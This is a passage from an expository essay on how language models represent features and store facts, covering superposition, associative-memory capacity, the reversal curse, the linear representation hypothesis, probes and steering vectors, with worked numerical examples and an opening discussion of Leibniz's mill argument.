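A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. To record which features are present, it adds up their directions, each scaled to length 1. The inner product of this sum with one feature's direction shows whether that feature is present. Suppose ten of 20,000 features are present in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A present feature gives 1 plus its overlaps, or inner products, with the other nine, and an absent one gives only overlaps. Because some overlaps are positive and others negative, they typically add up to only about 0.1. With 1,000 features present at once, the overlaps would add up to about 1, as much as a present feature's own contribution.

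Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since a sentence about Warsaw is unrelated to most of the facts a model stores. Under this assumption, the hundred neurons per dimension that Elhage and colleagues estimated are not an obstacle in themselves.

### Represented but not accessible

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each scaled by the feature's value. A feature is linearly accessible if the inner product of the hidden state with some fixed vector, called a probe vector, gives the feature's value to within a small error.

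A hidden state can represent a feature even when no probe vector gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0), "pond" is (0, 1) and "park" is (1, 1), and only one of them is ever present. The hidden state then always identifies the feature, so all three are represented. But a probe vector for "park" would have to give 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No vector does this, because its dot product with (1, 1) is always the sum of its dot products with the other two.

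The distinction affects how many dimensions a network needs. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. If any method of reading them is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a result known since 2006 from the theory of signal compression. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that roughly (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed if any method is allowed, and quadruples them if reading must be linear. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

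In the small example, ReLU(x + y − 1) reads "park" correctly. But Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to probes that add a constant and apply an activation function, so such a step doesn't raise the limit much in general.

They also show that a feature's probe vector can differ from the vector that represents it, just as Smolensky's unbinding vectors can differ from the role vectors. To keep features from interfering, each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. A large cosine between two features' representation vectors therefore doesn't prove that the features interfere, unless all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

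These theorems establish how many features could fit, which removes the objection that a few thousand dimensions are too few in principle. They don't establish how many features a trained model contains.

### Adding up facts

The same near-perpendicularity lets a single matrix store many facts. In an associative memory, each fact is a pair of vectors, a key for the question and a value for the answer. The simplest version works like Smolensky's role binding, with values in place of words and keys in place of roles. It takes the outer product of each fact's value and key, then adds these products into one matrix, W. Multiplying W by a key retrieves the matching value.

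With keys k₁, k₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, multiplying W by the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + v₃(k₃ · k₁) + …

The first term is the right value, scaled by the squared length of the key. The other terms are noise, and they are small if the other keys are nearly perpendicular to that key.

Here is a case with three facts in two dimensions.

| Fact | Key | Value | Rows of the outer product |
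|---|---|---|---|
| France – Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Japan – Tokyo | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) and (0, 0) |
| Peru – Lima | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

The sum W has rows (1, −1) and (2, 1). Multiplying it by the key for France gives (1, 2). This is the vector for Paris plus noise of (0, 1), which comes from the Peru fact because the keys for Peru and France overlap. For every key, the correct one of the three values still has the largest inner product with the output.

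| Question | Result | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo | Score for Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 2) | **3** | −1 | −2 |
| Japan | (−1, 1) | 0 | **1** | −1 |
| Peru | (0, −3) | −3 | 0 | **3** |

So four weights hold three facts. Subtracting the outer product for Peru would delete that fact and leave the other two. Perpendicular keys would remove the noise, but only two of them fit in a plane. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) notes that one-hot vectors with d entries limit a matrix to d facts, so storing more requires overlapping keys.

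Training can produce such a matrix without anyone designing it. The score of a value v for a key k is the sum of vᵢWᵢⱼkⱼ over all entries of W, so increasing the weight Wᵢⱼ changes the score at the rate vᵢkⱼ, which is the matching entry of the outer product of v and k. Nichani and colleagues point out that, for a simple error function, one step of ordinary training produces the sum of outer products.

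### How many facts fit

Suppose there are p facts, and the keys and values are random vectors with d entries and lengths close to 1. The right answer then scores about 1, and each wrong answer's score is noise with a typical size of √p/d. For 13,200 facts in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.115. The highest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p) times this typical size, which here is 4.36 × 0.115, or about 0.5.

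The right answers' scores contain noise of the same size. Most of them are near 1, but the lowest of the 13,200 is also about 0.5. At this point the simple sum begins to make mistakes. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the general condition for the sum to get every fact right is that p log p / d² stays below 1/8.

Other matrices do better. In the limit of many dimensions, the best possible matrix stores every fact as long as

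p log p / d² < 1/2,

and above this limit no matrix does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the figure with methods from statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each question has its own set of wrong answers. Barnfield and colleagues conjectured it independently and later proved it for the original problem, in which all the questions share the same answers. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,500 facts in a million weights, or one fact for every 21 weights or so.

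The simple sum gives every fact the same weight, although some right answers win by a wide margin and others barely win or lose. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix leaves the distribution of wrong scores unchanged but reduces the spread of the right scores, so that all of them end up just above the highest wrong score. Barnfield and colleagues construct a matrix that comes as close to the limit as desired. They set aside a small share of the dimensions and store all the facts in the rest by simple summation. For each fact whose right answer leads by too little, they then add an outer product in the reserved dimensions, weighted by the shortfall. As the number of dimensions grows, both the reserved share and the share of facts that need repair shrink towards zero.

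The limit rises further if the right answer only has to rank near the top, which may be enough if later layers can pick it from a shortlist. The table below uses a formula from Barnfield and colleagues for this case. The formula allows a vanishing share of the facts to fail.

| Method and standard | Facts in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|
| One-hot keys, all facts right | 1,000 |
| Simple sum, all facts right | about 13,200 |
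| Best matrix, all facts right | about 46,500 |
| Trained matrix, right answer in the top 1% | about 123,000 |

The last three figures come from laws that are exact only in the limit of infinite dimensions, and they converge slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues found in experiments that finite matrices stored more than the law predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the required d² is 2p log p minus a correction of 3p log log p, which would raise the 46,500 figure to about 67,000.

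The assumption of random embeddings matters more for language models. In a trained model, the vectors for France and Spain are similar, so facts about them interfere more than they would if the vectors were random. The assumption also excludes the alternative that Ravfogel and colleagues develop, because random embeddings carry no relational structure. These calculations also assume that each fact has a different answer. Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity of a linear memory may fall to about d if many questions share an answer, as when thousands of towns are in France.

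### Feed-forward layers as memories

A feed-forward block computes Bσ(Ax), where x is the hidden state. Each row of A can serve as a key and the matching column of B as its value. The block takes the inner product of x with every key, applies the nonlinear function σ, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. Without σ, the block is the same as the associative memory described earlier.

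Using ReLU as σ removes the noise in the three-fact example. The inner products of the key for France with the three keys are 1, 0 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so Peru contributes nothing and the output is exactly (1, 1), the vector for Paris. The answers for Japan and Peru are also free of noise, though the vector for Lima comes out twice as long.

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this key–value reading of feed-forward layers in 2021. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find the layers that hold a given fact. They added noise to the subject's embedding until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single hidden states to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward blocks. Meng and colleagues then changed individual facts by adding one outer product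 to a feed-forward block's matrix, the operation an associative memory uses to store a fact.

In the ReLU example, every fact has its own row of A and column of B. In 1,000 dimensions that would take 2,000 weights per fact, compared with about 21 for the best single matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward block can use far fewer weights per fact than the ReLU example does. They give A random entries and let every fact use all the rows of A. With a suitable B, the block behaves like an associative memory in which each overlap between keys is raised to some power. An overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.001 when squared, while the right key's overlap with itself stays at 1. The number of facts such a block can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

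Nichani and colleagues extend the result to a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and name the corresponding object. It can answer every question if the number of weights in either its attention or its feed-forward block grows almost in proportion to the number of facts. The architecture therefore doesn't determine where facts are stored, and finding out requires experiments on each model, like those of Meng and colleagues. In a simplified version, Nichani and colleagues also found that training passes through a stage in which the model ignores the subject. If asked for the capital of France, it would name capitals in general before learning to name Paris.

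Large models seem to be about this efficient. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that several studies found the number of facts trained language models store grows with their size at the best rate information theory allows. They also built blocks by hand in which the number of stored facts grows at the same rate as in trained ones, and which need 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. The first part of such a block turns each key into a short code for its value, and a final matrix expands the code.

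Dugan and colleagues' design doesn't require random embeddings. Returning the value's own vector isn't always best. If Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (2, 0), returning Paris's own vector gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 2, so Rome wins. Returning (−1, 0) gives Paris −1 and Rome −2, so Paris wins. Dugan and colleagues measured how easily the best outputs separate a set of values. This measure accounted for over 97% of the variation in the size of the block needed, for both trained and constructed blocks.

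In a one-layer transformer, Dugan and colleagues replaced the whole block with another that held different facts. The model then gave the new answers, and its error on other tokens rose by only about 3%. This is good evidence that such a block can work as a separable memory, but weaker evidence about large models, where many layers may contribute to one answer. Dugan and colleagues also found that the blocks that pack in the most facts are harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

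Packing facts tightly also makes them harder to learn. The capacity formulas show that a suitable matrix exists, but training may not find it. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first few training steps of a one-layer transformer that must find one informative token in a sequence and recall its label. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings overlap more and the model needs more training examples. For short sequences, the model can reach nearly optimal storage with nearly the minimum number of examples. For long ones, it needs either more weights or more data.

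### Why facts don't reverse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. They trained models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", and the models could not name her when given the film. When they asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

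*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) emphasises that a proper test reverses the relation as well as the names. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies "Bob's wife is Alice", but "a dog is an animal" doesn't imply "an animal is a dog", so a model is right not to make the second inference.

An associative memory has the same one-way character. The matrix W in the three-fact example takes France to Paris. Its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the transpose by the vector for Paris gives (3, 0), which scores highest for France, so the weights contain enough information to recall the fact in either direction. But a transformer only multiplies by its matrices in the forward direction. It also uses a separate input vector when it reads Paris, and in many models that vector has little to do with the output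 vector for Paris. To get from Paris to France, the network needs a second entry, with Paris as the key and France as the value.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer with one-hot vectors for people. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the weight in Alice's column and Bob's row. The reverse fact depends on the weight in Bob's column and Alice's row, as in the family table and its transpose. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives every possible wife of Bob the same score.

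The failure persists in recent models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested a small transformer trained from scratch and Gemma-3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The small model was trained on 39,800 sentences, which stated 200 facts in one direction only and all the others in both. After ordinary next-token training, both models answered close to 0% of the reversed questions correctly. Training on many facts stated in both directions therefore didn't teach them to reverse a fact stated in only one.

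Other kinds of training help. BERT learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it sometimes has to predict the first name in a sentence from the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained Gemma to predict each full sentence after seeing a copy with words hidden. The small transformer received both kinds of training in separate runs.

| Data set | Filling in hidden words | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method, first name never hidden |
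|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, small transformer | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column supports the one-way account, because the models recalled the first name only if training had required them to predict it. BERT did better than Gemma on both sets of sentences with far fewer parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

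Ma and colleagues found a remedy that does not require training on the reverse fact. They added training sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Their proof relies on the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method, to produce matrices with a small nuclear norm. A matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along independent directions.

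A simplified case with one couple shows the effect. Let the first row and column stand for Alice and the second for Bob, and let x be the weight from Bob to Alice. With only the forward fact, the matrix has rows (0, x) and (1, 0). Its nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. The identity sentences add a weight from each person to themselves, so the rows become (1, x) and (1, 1). For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is then √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x is 1. Choosing the simpler matrix, the one with the smaller nuclear norm, therefore gives the reverse fact the same weight as the forward fact.

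With these extra sentences, a pretrained model with one billion parameters answered up to 50% of reversed questions about realistic facts, compared with almost none before. Ma and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse isn't an unavoidable limit of next-token training. Neither their result nor the masking experiments show how often today's largest models fail, since those models are far bigger and may have read many facts in both directions.

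A model can answer a question and its reverse without storing them as one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the vectors inside the feed-forward blocks when their successful models answered each question, and found that the vectors for a question and its reverse were far apart. They then tested whether the difference between a fact and its reverse had a recognisable direction, as the difference between king and queen does. For the model trained with masked copies, a linear classifier could not tell these differences from those between unrelated facts. For the model that filled in hidden words, the classifier mostly confused them with differences between facts about the same subject. Both results suggest that the models store two separate entries, although a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear rule that connects them.

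## Where concepts are directions and where they are not

Coda-Forno and colleagues used classifiers to search the models' internal vectors for a direction that would mark a fact and its reverse. Most research on hidden states relies on such searches, which assume the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their vector spaces. A feature can be almost any property, such as the sentiment of a review or the gender of a noun. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

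### Some features, or all of them

The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all the features a network uses are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but no number of them can refute the weak one, because it allows exceptions. Supporting examples don't generalise well. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" in one model is little evidence about gender bias in sentences about nurses, or about another model.

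Even the strong version is hard to refute without a definition of "feature". If nobody can find a direction for some concept, the network may be using other features that people have no words for.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a more precise version. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, points out that researchers had used the term for at least three things:

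- The differences between paired words, such as king and queen, are parallel.
- A linear probe can predict the concept from a hidden state.
- Adding a certain vector to a hidden state, known as steering, changes the concept in the output and nothing else.

Vector differences, probes and the effect of adding a vector to a hidden state are linked because a model scores each token by the inner product of the final hidden state h with that token's output vector. After softmax, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are h · (queen − king), so the difference between the two output vectors is a probe. Adding a vector v to h changes these log odds by v · (queen − king).

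Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The difference for sex is (1, 0) in both languages, and the difference for language is (1, 1) for both sexes. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also shifts the language towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead changes the sex without changing the language, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. The right steering vector for sex is therefore (1, −1), even though the right probe is the word difference (1, 0).

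A change of coordinates makes the sex difference and the steering vector the same. Multiplying the output vectors by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns the sex difference into (1, 0) and the language difference into (0, 1). Multiplying the hidden states by the compensating matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), turns the steering vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Park and colleagues choose coordinates this way so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the change does not affect the model's output probabilities.

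This version needs pairs of words that differ in only one respect. In Llama 2 7B, pairs for gender, translation, plurals and capitals behaved as predicted, but pairs of a part and a whole did not. Lee and colleagues add that this version doesn't naturally cover features without a counterpart. One such feature is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened it, the model wrote about the bridge.

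### Black or white, mine or yours

In research on the board game Othello, the result depended on how the feature was defined. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or any description of the board.

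The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the network's hidden states. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they used 64 two-layer classifiers, each labeling one square as black, white or blank. These nonlinear probes worked well but linear ones did poorly, so the network seemed to have a nonlinear model of the board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the probes' labels for each disc to "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

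| Method | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probe for colour learned fairly little. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

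The labels matter so much because a disc's colour is an exclusive or of two facts, whose disc it is and who is to move. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. No weighted sum of the two facts can compute this, but a probe with a ReLU step can. If the network had stored colour as a direction, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would have failed instead of the one for colour.

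A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, Nanda and colleagues chose a square and added its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden states at each layer. If the network relies on these directions, its predictions should become the legal moves of the altered board. In 1,000 positions, they counted the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal moves that it predicted. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, it was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

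The evidence is less clear late in the game. From about the halfway point, the network increasingly often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But interventions in the endgame still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcut.

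### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues want any claim about linear representation to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and to say whether the feature can be read from the hidden state h or whether the model uses it. The first claim requires a matrix W and a vector b such that Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. The second requires that a specified change to h changes the output in the predicted way.

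In the Othello network, for example, a linear probe at layer 4 correctly classifies 99% of squares in held-out games as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The same claim is false for "black" and "white". Claims this precise can be tested, but each covers only one feature in one model. Lee and colleagues accept this limit and consider "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" too vague to answer.

Being able to read a feature from a direction also doesn't show that the direction contains all the information about that feature. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) looks for a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, that contains everything the hidden state encodes about a concept. Deleting such a subspace removed most of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural. In two language models, changing only the part of the hidden state inside a subspace gave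 precise control over at least one concept in the generated word.

### Circles, spirals and shells

Several features are not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

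If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of length-1 vectors, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. The inner product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A cut-off of 0.8 picks out Monday, so this direction is enough to answer "Is it Monday?" It isn't enough to answer "Which day is it?", because the two days in each pair have the same inner product. A second inner product, with a vector at right angles to Monday's in the plane of the circle, distinguishes them.

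The circle's two coordinates, x and y, don't vary independently. If x is 0.62, y can only be 0.78 or −0.78. A defender of the strong version could still call them two features, but it is more natural to treat the day as one feature with two dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats this as compatible with linearity. The day can still be read using only inner products, and a fixed rotation matrix moves it to the next day. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one direction, but not to the claim that linear structure carries meaning.

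The same goes for spirals, which other researchers have found in how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers. A spiral combines a circle with a straight line. For example, a network could represent a number's size as a position along the line and its last digit as a point on the circle, which moves 36 degrees for each unit. Then 13 and 23 would share a point on the circle but have different positions along the line. Adding 6 would rotate the point by 216 degrees and shift the position by 6, which is an affine map.

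Representations arranged in nested shells, like the layers of an onion, are a more serious exception. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied recurrent networks that had to memorise and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude rather than direction.

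A number line shows the difficulty. Suppose we represent token A as 1 and token B as −1, and store a pair of tokens as the first number plus a tenth of the second.

| Sequence | Stored number | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 | A |
| AB | 0.9 | B |
| BA | −0.9 | A |
| BB | −1.1 | B |

The sign of the stored number gives the first token, but the second token alternates from row to row, so no single cut-off can separate its values. A network has to decode the first token, subtract its contribution and then decode the second from the remainder. The stored number is still a sum of one contribution per token, so in Garg and colleagues' terms the second token is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

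Larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 units, learned to give each position its own linear subspace, so the shells may be a way to save space. The shells appeared in networks that weren't transformers and were trained on an artificial task. They refute the strong version as a law about all neural networks, but it may still hold for large transformers.

### A ring or seven spokes

If the weekdays lie on a circle, points between two days might also mean something, such as Monday night or "Monday or Tuesday". The study that found the circles reported that they reflect a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this for the weekdays, based on work with three models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B.

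Researchers fitted a smooth ring through the average hidden states for the seven days. Then, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the hidden state at the day's name around the ring in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Earlier work had found that networks react less to small changes around hidden states that occur naturally. By this measure, the natural states formed seven spokes from the centre, one for each day, and the arcs between them looked unnatural. Part of the effect came from the output scores for the names of the days, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names. Moving the hidden state in a late layer changed the output more smoothly.

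They also looked for inputs that would fall between the directions for neighbouring days. In sentences like "It was 11 pm on Monday", late hours moved the hidden state towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The time of day had its own direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays.

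The next test checked whether the model uses the small movements along the ring to predict the hour. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model predicts an hour. Moving the hidden state part of the way round the ring towards a neighbouring day had almost no effect on that hour. A step of the same length along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The small movements along the ring vary with the time of day, and a probe might read them, but the model doesn't seem to use them to predict the hour.

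Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the hidden state along a spoke rather than from one spoke to the next. The hidden states also clustered around the seven days in ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This evidence suggests that each day is close to being a direction after all, and that the seven directions share a plane. Their order around the circle still matters because models use it to count days.

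### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

The argument that connects word differences, probes and steering starts from the formula for next-token probabilities. That formula includes only the final layer's hidden state, so the argument proves nothing about earlier layers. Yet Lee and colleagues find that the clearest evidence for linear features comes from the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear features in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory gives the most reason to expect linear ones. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

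Park and colleagues found that concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, have nearly perpendicular directions in their coordinates. This second piece of support is weaker than it first seemed, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Critics also showed that whitening, which rescales a space so that the data vary equally in every direction, can produce right angles between unrelated vectors. We would therefore expect right angles between concepts even if the theory were wrong. Parallel differences are better evidence, because a cosine of 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions is about 19 times the typical value for random directions.

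Significance tests have a similar weakness. They can reject the hypothesis that vectors are arranged at random in some specified way, but many nonlinear arrangements aren't random either, so a rejection doesn't show that the arrangement is linear.

### When steering fails

Adding a vector meant to represent a concept often fails to strengthen that concept, though it should do so reliably if the concept is a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He computed each vector by averaging the differences in hidden states between paired inputs, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Adding the vector to the model's hidden states works on average for many behaviours, but for some it has little effect, and on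 individual questions it can push the answer the wrong way.

The cosine between the individual differences and their average predicted how reliable steering would be, and so did how well the average direction separated examples that showed the behaviour from those that didn't.

Two sets of pairs can have the same average difference even if only one set's differences point in nearly the same direction as that average. The differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.45 with it. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it leaves out most of the difference within each pair.

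Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this conclusion, but a steering failure doesn't prove that the representation is nonlinear. A personality trait may combine several features, each with its own direction, and the questions may mix them in different proportions.

Braun also found that seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector that steers successfully need not be *the* direction of the concept. The hidden states in the king and queen example could have a third entry that no output vector used. Then (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) would steer equally well, although their cosine similarity is only 0.27.

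### Which changes of coordinates count

In the king and queen example, the cosine between a probe and a steering vector was 0.71 in the original coordinates and 1 in the new ones, though the output probabilities were the same in both. Whether the probe and the steering vector "point the same way" depends on which coordinate changes count as redescriptions. Yao and colleagues argue that every claim about linear representation needs an answer to this question. In mathematics, a set of reversible changes is a group if it contains the reverse of each change and the result of making any two in succession. The group's action is the rule for how each change affects the vectors.

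Steering vectors and probes change differently when the hidden states are multiplied by an invertible matrix A. A steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep giving the same readings. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so they are easy to mistake for the same kind of object.

The more changes a claim allows, the fewer properties it can describe. Each change in the table may include adding a constant vector.

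| Permitted changes | Properties that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Parallelograms, planes, and what a suitably adjusted probe can read |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Also the angles between differences |
| Rotations and reflections only | Also lengths and distances |

If the days lie on a circle, an invertible matrix can stretch the circle into an ellipse. This changes the distances between neighbouring days but keeps the days in one plane and in the same order around the ellipse.

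Some changes leave the network's function untouched, so researchers can't freely choose which changes to permit. In standard attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix leaves every score the same if the keys are multiplied by the compensating matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) takes keys at (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes their cosine from 0.71 to 0. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. It may still work well in practice, but cosines between keys can't explain what the model computes.

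Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained set of weights are real facts about those weights, but anyone who wants to generalise a claim about them must show that it holds across training runs. McCann's nine copies of a small model offer some evidence of this kind, since a rotation, which preserves angles, was enough to align their features.

Some linear properties need no such check, because they follow from the output probabilities alone. Suppose that a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose also that the log odds of "yes" over "no" always equal twice the log odds of "the" over "le" as the next word after the text alone, plus 1. Writing the log odds as inner products gives

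h(text + question) · (yes − no) = 2 h(text) · (the − le) + 1.

The vector 2(the − le) is therefore a probe that extracts the answer from the text's hidden state before the question is asked. Any other model with the same probabilities satisfies the same equation with its own vectors, so it has such a probe too.

Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare a model's final hidden state after a text with its final hidden state after the same text plus a question. They call the question linear if one affine map turns the first state into the part of the second that determines the answer, whatever the text. If the map relies only on the parts of the vectors that affect the scores, then either all models with the same output probabilities have this property or none do. Valer and colleagues tested a property of this type with their probes for tense and truth.

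The theorem applies only to final hidden states, and it assumes that the models share a vocabulary and have exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have. It doesn't guarantee parallel differences between whole vectors, yet researchers keep seeing them in plots of trained models' vectors. Marconato and colleagues infer that the parts of the vectors that don't affect the scores must be small in practice, and suggest that the training algorithm, the architecture or the choice of dimension may keep them small.

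## Why arithmetic seems the wrong kind of thing to hold meaning

Someone can accept that a probe reads a sentence's tense from Llama's hidden states and still deny that this has anything to do with meaning. The usual reason is that the network is "just matrix multiplication". As an argument, this has three premises:

1. A language model does nothing but arithmetic on lists of numbers.
2. No single step of arithmetic understands or means anything.
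3. If no step in a process understands or means anything, neither does the whole process.

It follows that language models neither understand nor mean anything. The first premise is close enough to the truth. Softmax and ReLU go beyond multiplying by fixed matrices, but anyone with a calculator and enough time could compute them. Few people would dispute the second premise, so the argument depends on the third, which two famous thought experiments seem to support.

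### Leibniz's mill

*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* quotes section 17 of *The Monadology* (1714), where Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive. If the machine were enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, the visitor would find "only parts that push one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

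Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is unclear how the argument reaches this conclusion. Some readers think it rests on the claim that shapes and motions can't explain perception. Others think it rests on the claim that a perceiving mind has a unity that a collection of parts would lack. The complaint about matrices is closer to the first reading.

The three-fact memory matrix described earlier, with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), contains four numbers, none of which is the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The 2 doesn't even belong to just one fact, since half of it comes from France and half from Peru. But multiplying the matrix by the key for France gives (1, 2), which scores highest for Paris. The fact can be found by following an input through to the output, but not by inspecting the entries one by one.

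Leibniz could reply that this explains only which numbers come out, and that perception is something more. He may be right about perception, but that is no reason to doubt that the matrix stores the fact.

### Searle's room

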